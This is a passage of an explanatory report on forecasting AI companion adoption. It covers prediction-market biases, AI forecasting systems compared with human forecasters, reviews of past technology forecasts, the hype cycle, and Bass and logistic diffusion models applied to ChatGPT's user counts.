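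Traders in a third market, on support rather than romance, are confident about the behaviour but may not be able to prove it. The blogger Scott Alexander created Manifold's *In 2028, will at least 350,000 (1/1000) Americans be talking*, which concerns monthly conversations with an AI therapist or coach. The price rose from 84% in April 2025 to 92% in February 2026, with 468 traders. Alexander had given the event only a 5% chance, and commenters wondered whether that was a typo or he had meant medically approved therapy. If asking ChatGPT for advice about anxiety or a fitness plan counts, the threshold of one American in a thousand is very easy to meet. Alexander promised to look for estimates when the time comes but offered "no guarantees".

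Metaculus also has a question on when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI. Its 92 forecasters gave a median of October 2032, with an interquartile range of 2029 to 2038. This could happen even if hardly anyone dates an AI every day. If each American knows 300 people, and 0.3% of people have dated an AI and talk about it openly, about 59% of Americans would know at least one of them (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰), assuming such people are spread evenly through the population.

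### Why distant prices stay wrong

All the open questions about AI companions have at least a year to run. Prices tend to be less accurate over such periods, partly because traders earn too little by correcting them. Maresca gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents when the true chance is 60%. A trader who notices can expect to make 10 cents, a 20% return. That is excellent if the market resolves tomorrow, but if it resolves in five years, a bond paying 4% a year would earn slightly more with much less risk.

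The problem is worse for people who want to bet against unlikely events. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and resolves in eight years. A trader who believes the true chance is 5% has to pay 90 cents to bet against it and expects to get back 95, a return of 0.7% a year. A trader who believes the chance is 15% pays 10 cents and expects to get back 15, a return of about 5% a year. The second trader might reasonably buy, but the first would earn more in a bank. Prices of unlikely events therefore stay too high and, for the same reason, prices of likely events stay too low.

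Maresca reports that an earlier analysis of more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, a former prediction market, found this pattern, with errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for distant events. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked it on a much larger scale, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le measured how far prices must be stretched away from 50% to match the frequency of actual outcomes. Leaving aside any general lean toward yes or no, the relationship is

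true odds = (odds implied by the price)ᵇ

where *b* is 1 if prices are well calibrated and greater than 1 if they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 more than a month ahead. At 1.32, a price of 10% corresponds to a true chance of about 5%, and a price of 70% to about 75%.

A market's subject matters as much as its horizon. More than a month ahead, *b* was 1.73 for politics but 0.96 for entertainment. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days and too cautious further ahead. Qiu and Qiu (2026) likewise found in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* that unlikely temperatures were overpriced mainly at longer horizons, while likely ones became much more overpriced in the last 12 hours. Their attempt to correct the prices with a simple statistical adjustment brought no significant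 improvement.

More trading doesn't reliably remove the bias. The median political market had 443 trades on Polymarket and 127 on Kalshi, yet Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average *b* of 1.45. On Kalshi, the largest political trades were made at less accurate prices than the smallest, but Le did not find this pattern to be robust on Polymarket.

None of this justifies using Le's average to raise Manifold's 68% to 73%. Le's longest category starts at one month, and a question about 2035 is a hundred times further away. Le also didn't separately analyse the leftover group that included technology launches, and all the trades involved real money. Manifold's play money changes users' incentives, which could make forecasts more or less accurate. Users can't buy bonds with mana, but if they tie it up until 2035, they can't bet it on markets that resolve next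 week. They also lose nothing of value by betting on what they would like to happen.

The large exchanges have tried to fix the problem by paying interest on open bets, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Too few long markets have finished since then to show whether this works, so Maresca simulated markets with AI language models as traders. The models put 75% of their wealth into the market when the event was four days away, but only 17% when it was two years away. Interest raised the two-year figure to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Even without interest, the bias was only 0.72 percentage points, much smaller than on Intrade. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. But the simulated traders had equally good information at both horizons, which real traders rarely have, and language models may be more patient and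 consistent than people who bet for fun.

### AI forecasting systems

Researchers and startups now build AI systems that forecast without a crowd. Most pair a general-purpose model with software that guides it to search for evidence, estimate base rates and combine several attempts. These systems have improved quickly, and people disagree about whether they now match the best human forecasters.

Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals scored higher in all four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the margins was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026 the best unmodified models scored close to the Metaculus community prediction but still well behind the professionals.

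Scott Alexander reads the more recent evidence differently. In his mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he argued that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. Metaculus estimates that specialised software improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Including that gain, Alexander put the best systems at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the professionals, and expected the systems to catch up in about six months. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the systems may already have caught up.

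In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. By the middle of the summer contest, it was fortieth. Of the ten best humans and AI systems in the spring, only two of each were near the top again. Fifty questions are too few to separate skill from luck at this level. This supports Alexander's view that nobody can yet say whether humans or AI systems forecast better, but it is little evidence that they are equally good.

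One founder's AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such profits don't measure accuracy on a typical question, because an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week for obvious mistakes, while a person might need hours to find one. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for the rest.

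The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance that no forecaster can remove. A tie between AI and human forecasters would fit both their prediction and Alexander's account. Results would distinguish the two views only if AI systems kept improving past the best humans, and Alexander thought it should become clear within a year or two whether they would.

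The contests are of limited help in predicting companion use in 2030 or 2035 because most of their questions resolve within months. Alexander tried two systems on a longer-term question, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The first answer took five minutes and cost $8. The forecasts are consistent, but they could all share the same mistake, and nobody can score them for 14 years. Alexander rejected the systems' estimates of a 1% and 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, partly because AI experts have beaten superforecasters at forecasting AI before.

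Inexpensive AI forecasts could still improve small markets like those on Manifold, where 35 people betting spare mana set the price. Alexander expects hundreds of AI systems to eventually bet on each question, including questions too obscure for a skilled person to spend an afternoon on. The systems might also help write clearer resolution criteria. But they can't make a company publish its monthly user numbers, and better forecasts would not have supplied the counts missing for the questions about Horizon Worlds and romantic companions.

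## Reviews of large sets of past technology forecasts

Forecasts for the metaverse and NFTs are famous because they failed, which makes them poor evidence about why forecasts fail. Suppose that 80 of 100 failed forecasts came from firms that sell advice. If 80 of 100 accurate forecasts also came from such firms, knowing the source would not help predict which forecasts fail, and studying only the failures would not reveal this. The same selection problem affects people who think forecasting works. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) writes that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal. Optimists list forecasts that look prescient, and pessimists list embarrassing ones.

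The remedy is to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out, score them all by the same rule, and check which features were more common among the accurate ones. Several researchers have done roughly this, although most of the forecasts they scored were about whether a technology would exist, not how many people would use it.

### Trend data and expert opinion

The largest of these projects was for the US Department of Defense. In 2011, analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, scored about 300 technology forecasts, and this work led to *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). In 2012, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

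Their scoring rule counts a forecast as correct if its error is no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Under this rule, the allowed error for Crypto.com's one-year forecast of a billion cryptocurrency owners would be less than four months.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a hit rate of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only horizon and method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best. Experts were better at predicting which events would eventually happen, but worse at predicting when.

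Open Philanthropy then paid the same team to examine forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) draws on 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team could check 435 of the forecasts. They covered population, the economy, energy and other subjects as well as technology. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

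| Method | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The gap between trends and expert opinion is large, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. All the forecasts in the second row came from one NASA document. Among the three documents that mainly used numerical trends, hit rates ranged from 20% to 68%. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the few reports sampled as much as the methods. The earlier and larger project is better evidence that trends beat expert opinion.

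Even a very large sample would not show whether a method caused a difference in accuracy, because forecasters choose their own methods. They can extend a numerical trend only if somebody has already measured the quantity for years, and such quantities may be easier to predict by any method. Muehlhauser makes the general point that only a randomised experiment, or something close to it, can show what caused differences in accuracy.

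The two projects got different results on how accuracy changes with forecast horizon. Mullins found hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, without the drop to 14% found in the earlier project. The scoring rule probably helps the longest forecasts, since a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a hit. But the earlier project used the same rule, so the choice of documents must matter too. Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour, and nearly a third of the forecasts that the analysts could check concerned population, which usually changes slowly.

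### Computing compared with other fields

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experienced technologists rated each prediction from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A prediction counted as a hit if its average rating was 2 or lower.

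About 45% of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's main list in *The Year 2000* came true. They seem to have expected 90–95%, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. They described a second list of 25 innovations as "less likely", with odds between one to five and five to one (17% to 83%), so they must have given the innovations on the main list more than an 83% chance.

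Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication as correct, but no more than half in any of the eight other fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributed the difference to the steady improvement and falling price of computers well before 1967, which let forecasters extend a trend that was already visible.

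Kott and Perconti found a similar difference in military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

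An average of 0.76 is surprisingly high for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, but the test was generous. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how many armies had adopted it. By this standard, forecasts of virtual-reality headsets, NFTs and virtual offices would all have counted as true. However, Kott and Perconti also removed forecasters' caveats, which may have lowered the score, and a perfect score was impossible because some forecasts contradicted each other, for example on whether aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns.

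The results for computing give some reason to trust forecasts of what AI companions will be able to do, but not forecasts of how many people will want one. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) looked back at 1960s forecasts by Kahn and Wiener and noted that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible, "but we don't want them".

The forecasting project TechCast predicts the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its forecasts ten years ahead are off by an average of only one to three years, according to figures that Kott and Perconti cite. This accuracy is less impressive because the project apparently relied on experts' opinions to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

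### Futurists and people who know a subject well

The software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, took the predictions that were old and clear enough to judge, and scored them exactly as written. Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and the business author Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Most of the other futurists' predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score usefully.

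Luu concluded that these futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about the subjects they discussed, and did not learn from their mistakes. They did much worse than people such as Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Luu also praised the foresight of Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who understood their industry in detail.

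But Luu chose this second group from memory, because they had been right, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. Plenty of people with deep knowledge may have made bad predictions that Luu did not remember. The same review includes one knowledgeable person who predicted badly, Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer, who dismissed the iPhone in 2007. The low scores of the futurists are reasonably good evidence about those futurists, but the idea that expertise made the others accurate is a plausible guess.

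Luu's results also seem to contradict the finding that trends beat opinion, because the futurists constantly extrapolated trends. Their mistakes often came from misjudging a trend or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. The actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was not accelerating. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that households would have many of them by 2005.

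### An AI report that grades itself

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends each edition with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if the partly right predictions get half credit.

| Topic | Predictions | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|
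| Industry, including adoption and products | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The high score for industry is encouraging for forecasting AI use, but it is based on only ten predictions. If two of the hits had been misses, the score would have been 55%. The category also mixes predictions about adoption with predictions about product launches and company decisions, which are easier to check and may be easier to get right.

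Many of the missed predictions were early. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. That was a miss in 2019, but chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Another common error was to predict a trend correctly but name the wrong company.

The report publishes its reasons for each grade and does not edit old predictions, which makes it much more transparent than most forecasters. But the people who made the predictions also grade them. This mattered most for the 2025 predictions, of which two were hits, three were misses and five were partly right. The score ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on how much credit the partial successes deserve. The predictions also lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and there is no simple baseline forecast to compare them with.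 The report argues that 48% is a good result because most of its predictions concerned unlikely events, but readers can't test this without knowing how likely the events seemed at the time.

### Forecasts that were far too low

Stories about experts who underestimated a technology are at least as popular as stories about hype, and often less reliable. For example, there is no good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM said there was a world market for about five computers. The most likely origin of the quote is a remark his son made in 1953 about a sales trip for one IBM model. The company had expected five orders and got 18. That forecast was too low by a factor of 3.6, but it covered one product and few potential customers.

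The best-known story about mobile phone forecasts has a better basis, but its details vary. In the early 1980s AT&T reportedly asked McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000, and McKinsey answered about 900,000. The Economist described this in 1999 as a forecast for the whole world, while many later versions apply it to the United States. At the end of 2000 there were about 109 million subscribers in the United States and more than 700 million worldwide, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 120 or about 800, depending on the version. People usually repeat the story without citing McKinsey's study, so it is hard to check what the consultants assumed about prices or coverage.

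Ballmer's forecast is much better documented. He told USA Today in April 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share, and suggested that Apple might get 2% or 3% of the mobile phone market. Apple's share later exceeded 10%. Ballmer was thinking of a $500 phone, and had not allowed for phone companies spreading the cost over monthly contracts or for how much more a phone would soon do.

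The usual example for solar power is the International Energy Agency, which projected in its 2010 outlook that world solar capacity would reach 180 gigawatts in 2024. Capacity passed that level in early 2015 and was roughly ten times as high by 2024. Calling such figures failed forecasts is a little unfair, because the agency presents them as scenarios that follow from particular government policies. But later editions also showed growth levelling off, while actual growth kept accelerating.

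These cases show that adoption forecasts can be too low by a factor of ten or even a hundred. They can't show how often this happens, because people remember them, like the metaverse forecasts, for being so wrong. In Kay's more systematic but still informal comparison, someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport, medicine and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the only large field where they would have expected too little. The recent forecasts of AI capabilities that proved too low fit this pattern.

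### The hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle, probably the most popular picture of how enthusiasm for a technology changes, is a curve of expectations over time. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users report poor results. They then rise more slowly to a "plateau of productivity", where Gartner says the innovation goes mainstream. Each year the firm places technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, present the curve as a model that helps companies decide when to adopt a technology.

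Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. According to the technology critic David Gerard, she adapted an earlier graph by a writer named Fosdick, who did not assume that technologies would follow the whole path. Fosdick expected only "technologies with a future" to grow as their vendors promised. That qualification makes the graph far less useful for prediction, because forecasters want to know in advance which technologies have a future.

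Judging by the available counts, Fosdick was right to include it. The investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's charts of emerging technologies up to 2016 and found that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies had moved from start to finish roughly as expected. Dozens appeared on the charts in only one year. In 2024 The Economist estimated that only about a fifth of technologies went through excitement and disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover. Others became common without any obvious trough.

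These percentages are rough because they depend on Gartner's choice of technologies and on a judgement about what counts as recovery, but they are still more useful than the curve. Someone who hears that the metaverse is in its trough of disillusionment might infer that a recovery is coming, when the base rate of recovery is closer to 40%. The curve also has no units for expectations and doesn't specify how many people use a technology on the plateau, so even placing a technology correctly on the curve would not yield an adoption forecast.

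### Who pays, and who checks

Forecasters often have reasons to exaggerate. Kay (2004) argues in *Why the future is not quite what it used to be* that consultants and journalists both benefit from making change seem fast, because their services and ideas then seem more urgent. Public agencies can have a similar interest. The US Federal Aviation Administration regulates commercial space launches but must also by law promote them, and it repeatedly overestimated demand for launches, according to New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts 1995-2017* (2026). The article adds that this dual role does not prove deliberate exaggeration.

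Clients also influence the form of a forecast. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, the futurist Hines (2009) recalls a project about life in 2025 sponsored by 18 large organisations. The sponsors understood why a range of possible futures was more honest, but insisted on a single best guess. Clients who insist on this may get a forecast that sounds more certain than the evidence supports, even from a forecaster with no stake in the answer.

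Few people check how forecasts turned out. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had ever scored them. Overcoming Bias' *On Futurism* predicts that audiences would mostly ignore forecasters' track records even if someone collected them.

Commercial forecasts plausibly lean optimistic, but the large reviews provide little direct evidence of this. In the Defense Department project, publication type had no significant effect, and government documents were about as accurate as other sources, though harder to interpret. Fye and colleagues also found that events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later, which seems to count against a general bias towards optimism. But this comparison leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, those of events that never happened. A proper test would compare forecasts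 of the same quantity by people with different financial interests, and none of these reviews did that.

Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. One 1964 forecast predicted a central store of data "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, it could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Luu could not score Kaku's many claims that something "may" happen, since they are true whether or not it does. In the sample that Mullins checked, 41% of forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. Reviewers also discard the vaguest forecasts, so their hit rates reflect only the more specific ones.

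### How much depends on the scorer

An obvious objection to all these studies is that the hit rates depend on the people doing the scoring. The differences can be enormous.

| Forecasts | Stricter score | More generous score |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's predictions | 7% (Luu) | 86% (Kurzweil's supporters) |
| Yegge's predictions from 2004 | 50%, as written | 78–89%, for getting the direction right |
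| Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book | 38% (Mullins) | 45% (Albright) |
| Military technology for 2020 | 76%, average score | 89%, counting any promising line of research |

The third row compares different selections of forecasts from the same book. It suggests that independent scorers who use explicit rules can reach fairly similar results. The widest gap is between an outside critic and people with a stake in the result. Other futurists have also given themselves good marks. The self-assessments that Hines collected, including his own, came out at about 67%. He described Albright's panel as "a little cold water".

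Careful outsiders can disagree about what a score means. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, judged the records of several past futurists more kindly than Luu did, but conceded on his blog Cold Takes that there was "no clear quantitative benchmark" for a good score. Luu replied that Karnofsky had misread one of the studies, in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky took 12% of the predictions to be true, but 12% was the share of all individual ratings that were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three predictions came out as true.

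The objection is a good reason not to rely on any single hit rate or compare 76% in one study with 14% in another. It matters less for comparisons within a study, where the same people applied the same rule to every forecast, because a lenient judge will usually raise the scores of all groups. Kott and Perconti tested this by changing the threshold for a valid forecast. When half credit was enough, 36 of 38 information forecasts passed, compared with 30 of 43 physical ones. When they required more than half, 32 and 27 passed, and the difference remained statistically significant.

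The best-supported pattern is that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found this, using different forecasts and different rules. The Defense Department work and its sequel both found that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate, but the same team did both. Only one of the two found that accuracy dropped after ten years. Luu's account of what good forecasters have in common is based on a handful of people.

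None of these teams scored a large sample of forecasts about how many people would use a consumer product. Even their most useful advice, to extend a measured trend, is hard to apply to AI companions, because survey data on them go back only a few years and the questions have often changed.

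## Statistical models of how technologies spread

Extending a trend requires a long record, which new products don't have. Forecasters who use diffusion models try to get round this by assuming that the number of users follows a particular curve over time. If the assumption is right, a few early counts might be enough to work out the rest of the curve, including the level at which it stops rising.

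### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known diffusion model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). (The title is a misprint of "New Product Growth Model for".) Bass assumed that people's readiness to buy a product for the first time depends on how many others already have it:

new adopters per year = (*p* + *q* × *N*/*M*) × (*M* − *N*)

*M* is the saturation level, the number of people who will ever adopt the product. *N* is the number who have adopted it so far, so *M* − *N* people have yet to adopt. Each year a fraction *p* of these remaining people adopt independently, for example because they saw an advertisement. Another fraction adopt by imitating people who already have the product. This fraction is *q*, the strength of imitation, multiplied by the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted.

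Across many past products, *p* has averaged about 0.03 and *q* about 0.38. Suppose a product with these values has 100 possible adopters. In the first year, 3 people adopt independently, because there is nobody to imitate yet. In the second year, about 2.9 of the remaining 97 people adopt independently (0.03 × 97) and about 1.1 imitate the first three (0.38 × 0.03 × 97).

| Year | Independent adopters | Imitators | Total so far |
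|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 27.3 |

Imitators outnumber independent adopters from the fourth year. Growth peaks in the eighth year, with 11 new adopters, and then slows because few people remain. Calculating once a year delays the peak, since new adopters can't influence anyone until the following year. If adoption happens continuously, growth peaks after

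ln(*q*/*p*) ÷ (*p* + *q*) = ln(12.67) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

when 46 of the 100 have adopted.

Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven durable goods, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products*, a 1995 review that Bass co-wrote, reports that the same pattern has recurred for many products and services in many countries. But a curve that fits a product's history well may still forecast badly, and products that flop early rarely leave enough data to fit a curve. The record therefore mostly describes how successful products spread, and a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new product will be one of them.

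### Why early data rarely fix the ceiling

If *p* is zero, so that all adoption is imitation, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve:

users at time *t* = *L* ÷ (1 + *a*e^(−*bt*))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *b* sets the speed of growth and *a* sets the starting point. While the number of users is far below the ceiling, the curve is almost the same as (*L*/*a*) × e^(*bt*), which is plain exponential growth. Doubling both *L* and *a* leaves this expression unchanged, so a forecaster can't tell from early counts whether the ceiling is one billion or two billion.

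The ceiling noticeably affects the curve only as growth slows, so it is hard to estimate before then. A logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling, so a forecaster who is sure that growth has peaked can estimate the ceiling by doubling the number of users at that point. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the 1980s on this problem and concludes that even partial data from a newly launched product don't determine the curve.

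*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* shows how to calculate margins of error for the Bass coefficients, and how large a sample is needed to forecast with a given accuracy. On data from eight innovations, its estimates were better than those from ordinary least squares, a simpler fitting method. However, these margins of error are valid only if the product follows a Bass curve.

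### ChatGPT's users under five ceilings

ChatGPT is a good test because OpenAI has repeatedly announced its number of users since 2023. The counts for November 2023 and October 2025 come from chief executive Sam Altman's keynote, as recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). The March and August 2025 counts come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. The February and July 2026 counts come from CTV News, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

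| Date | Users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| End of July 2026 | over 1 billion |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The next table shows logistic curves with five different ceilings. Each curve passes through the first and last counts, so comparing its October 2025 value with the actual count shows how well it fits in between.

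| Assumed ceiling | October 2025 (actual: over 800 million) | September 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 810 million | 1.35 billion | 1.40 billion |
| 1.5 billion | 759 million | 1.41 billion | 1.50 billion |
| 2 billion | 651 million | 1.65 billion | 1.99 billion |
| 3 billion | 590 million | 1.95 billion | 2.94 billion |
| 5 billion | 556 million | 2.24 billion | 4.73 billion |

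The forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 3.4, almost entirely because they assume different ceilings. The lowest ceiling fits best, and the highest underestimates the October 2025 count by about 30%. But a logistic curve has three unknowns, so it can usually pass exactly through any three counts from a growing series, leaving no data to check it. The close fit therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT will level off at about 1.4 billion users.

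Repeating the calculation with only the data available at earlier dates gives very different ceilings. In October 2025, the counts for November 2023, March 2025 and October 2025 implied a ceiling of about 2.1 billion users. That curve would have forecast 1.35 billion users for the end of July 2026, about a third more than the roughly 1 billion that OpenAI announced. Replacing the March 2025 count with the July 2026 figure would have cut the ceiling to 1.09 billion, which OpenAI passed within two months.

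OpenAI's own expectations were also too high. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Information reported that it was still just short of that number seven months later. The target was close to a simple extrapolation. If weekly users had kept growing at their average rate from March to October 2025, they would have reached about 990 million by the end of the year.

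CTV News attributes ChatGPT's slowdown in early 2026 partly to stronger competition, so the slowdown need not mean that ChatGPT was running out of potential users. A person who moves to a rival chatbot is still using AI. The ceiling for one product can therefore be much lower than the ceiling for the whole category.

Some of the sudden rise since July could come from OpenAI counting more products. The count grew by about 100 million in the five months to July and then by nearly 200 million in the next two. OpenAI's wording also changed, from weekly ChatGPT users in 2025 to "active users" of its models in July 2026 and "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in September. With so few data points, a change of definition could alter the estimated ceiling by hundreds of millions.

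### People who stop using a product

The Bass model describes first purchases, so its total number of adopters can never fall. This simplification is reasonable for refrigerators, which people usually keep for years and then replace, but it works badly for apps, which people can abandon the day they install them.

Suppose 30% of the current users in the worked example give up the product each year and never come back. The number who have ever adopted it follows the same curve as before, but the number still using it peaks at 31 in the ninth year. By the fifteenth year, 98 of the 100 people have adopted the product, but only 13 still use it.

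Downloads and registrations behave like the first number. They rise quickly, slow down and level off even if most users leave, so a Bass curve can fit them very well. A forecaster who treats the saturation level as the future number of users would predict 100 in this example, when the true number is heading towards zero, and the good fit would not reveal the error. Forecasters could have made this mistake with Horizon Worlds' 45 million app downloads or Second Life's millions of registered residents.

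Counts of weekly or monthly users are better because they exclude people who have left. But a logistic curve with a positive growth rate can't turn downward, whatever data the forecaster uses, so it would be of little use for predicting the decline of a fad.

Ownership figures have a similar weakness. Vartanova and colleagues surveyed American adults in 2022 and a new sample in 2025. Ownership of virtual-reality headsets rose from 11% to 17% of respondents' households, although annual shipments fell over much of that period. Ownership can rise while shipments fall because people still own headsets they no longer use. Ownership of some other products fell, including wearable health monitors (from 14% to 8%) and smart speakers (from 39% to 34%). The basic Bass model doesn't allow ownership to fall, though the samples were small enough that some of these falls could be chance.

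The basic model also keeps its coefficients and saturation level fixed. Later versions add prices, advertising, and new generations of a product that replace old ones. These additions make the model more realistic, but a forecaster must predict the prices and launch dates too.

### Extrapolating other trends

A larger literature extrapolates technical progress instead of the number of users. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched two academic databases and found 5,498 records from 1990 to 2022. Screening titles and abstracts left 327 articles, of which only 25 met all their requirements. One requirement was testing the forecasting method on held-out data.

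The reviewers excluded studies of adoption. The 25 studies they included forecast quantities such as the cost of solar panels, the fuel efficiency of aircraft and the number of patents in a field. S-shaped and other growth curves were the most common methods, with 28 of 72 uses. Machine learning had 19, including nine uses of linear regression, a statistical method more than two centuries old.

No method consistently performed best. Oliveira and colleagues tried nine methods on two welding technologies, and a different one came out best for each. Three studies compared the Bass model with alternatives, and an alternative beat it each time, but the studies applied it to patents and technical performance, not to buyers. The best performer was often a method that the study had introduced. Researchers have little reason to publish a new method that does worse than existing ones, so these results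 are weaker evidence than they appear.

Meng and colleagues, whose study is covered in the review, compared expert and trend-based forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies. The trend-based forecasts were closer to the actual costs, but both kinds tended to predict slower reductions than occurred. This adds to the evidence from past technology forecasts that measured trends are more accurate than expert opinion. It also shows that extrapolation isn't always too optimistic.

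Farmer and Lafond used data on 53 technologies to forecast that solar panels would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, but they also gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Most adoption forecasts handle uncertainty less well because they don't include a range of likely outcomes. A range for ChatGPT's adoption would be far too narrow if it reflected only how far the data points scatter around one chosen curve, because most of the uncertainty is about the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops growing.

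### Predicting ownership from a product's attributes

Vartanova and colleagues tried to predict ownership of a product without using its sales history. They reasoned that if useful, enjoyable and easy-to-use products tend to become common, ratings of these qualities might indicate how common a new product would be.

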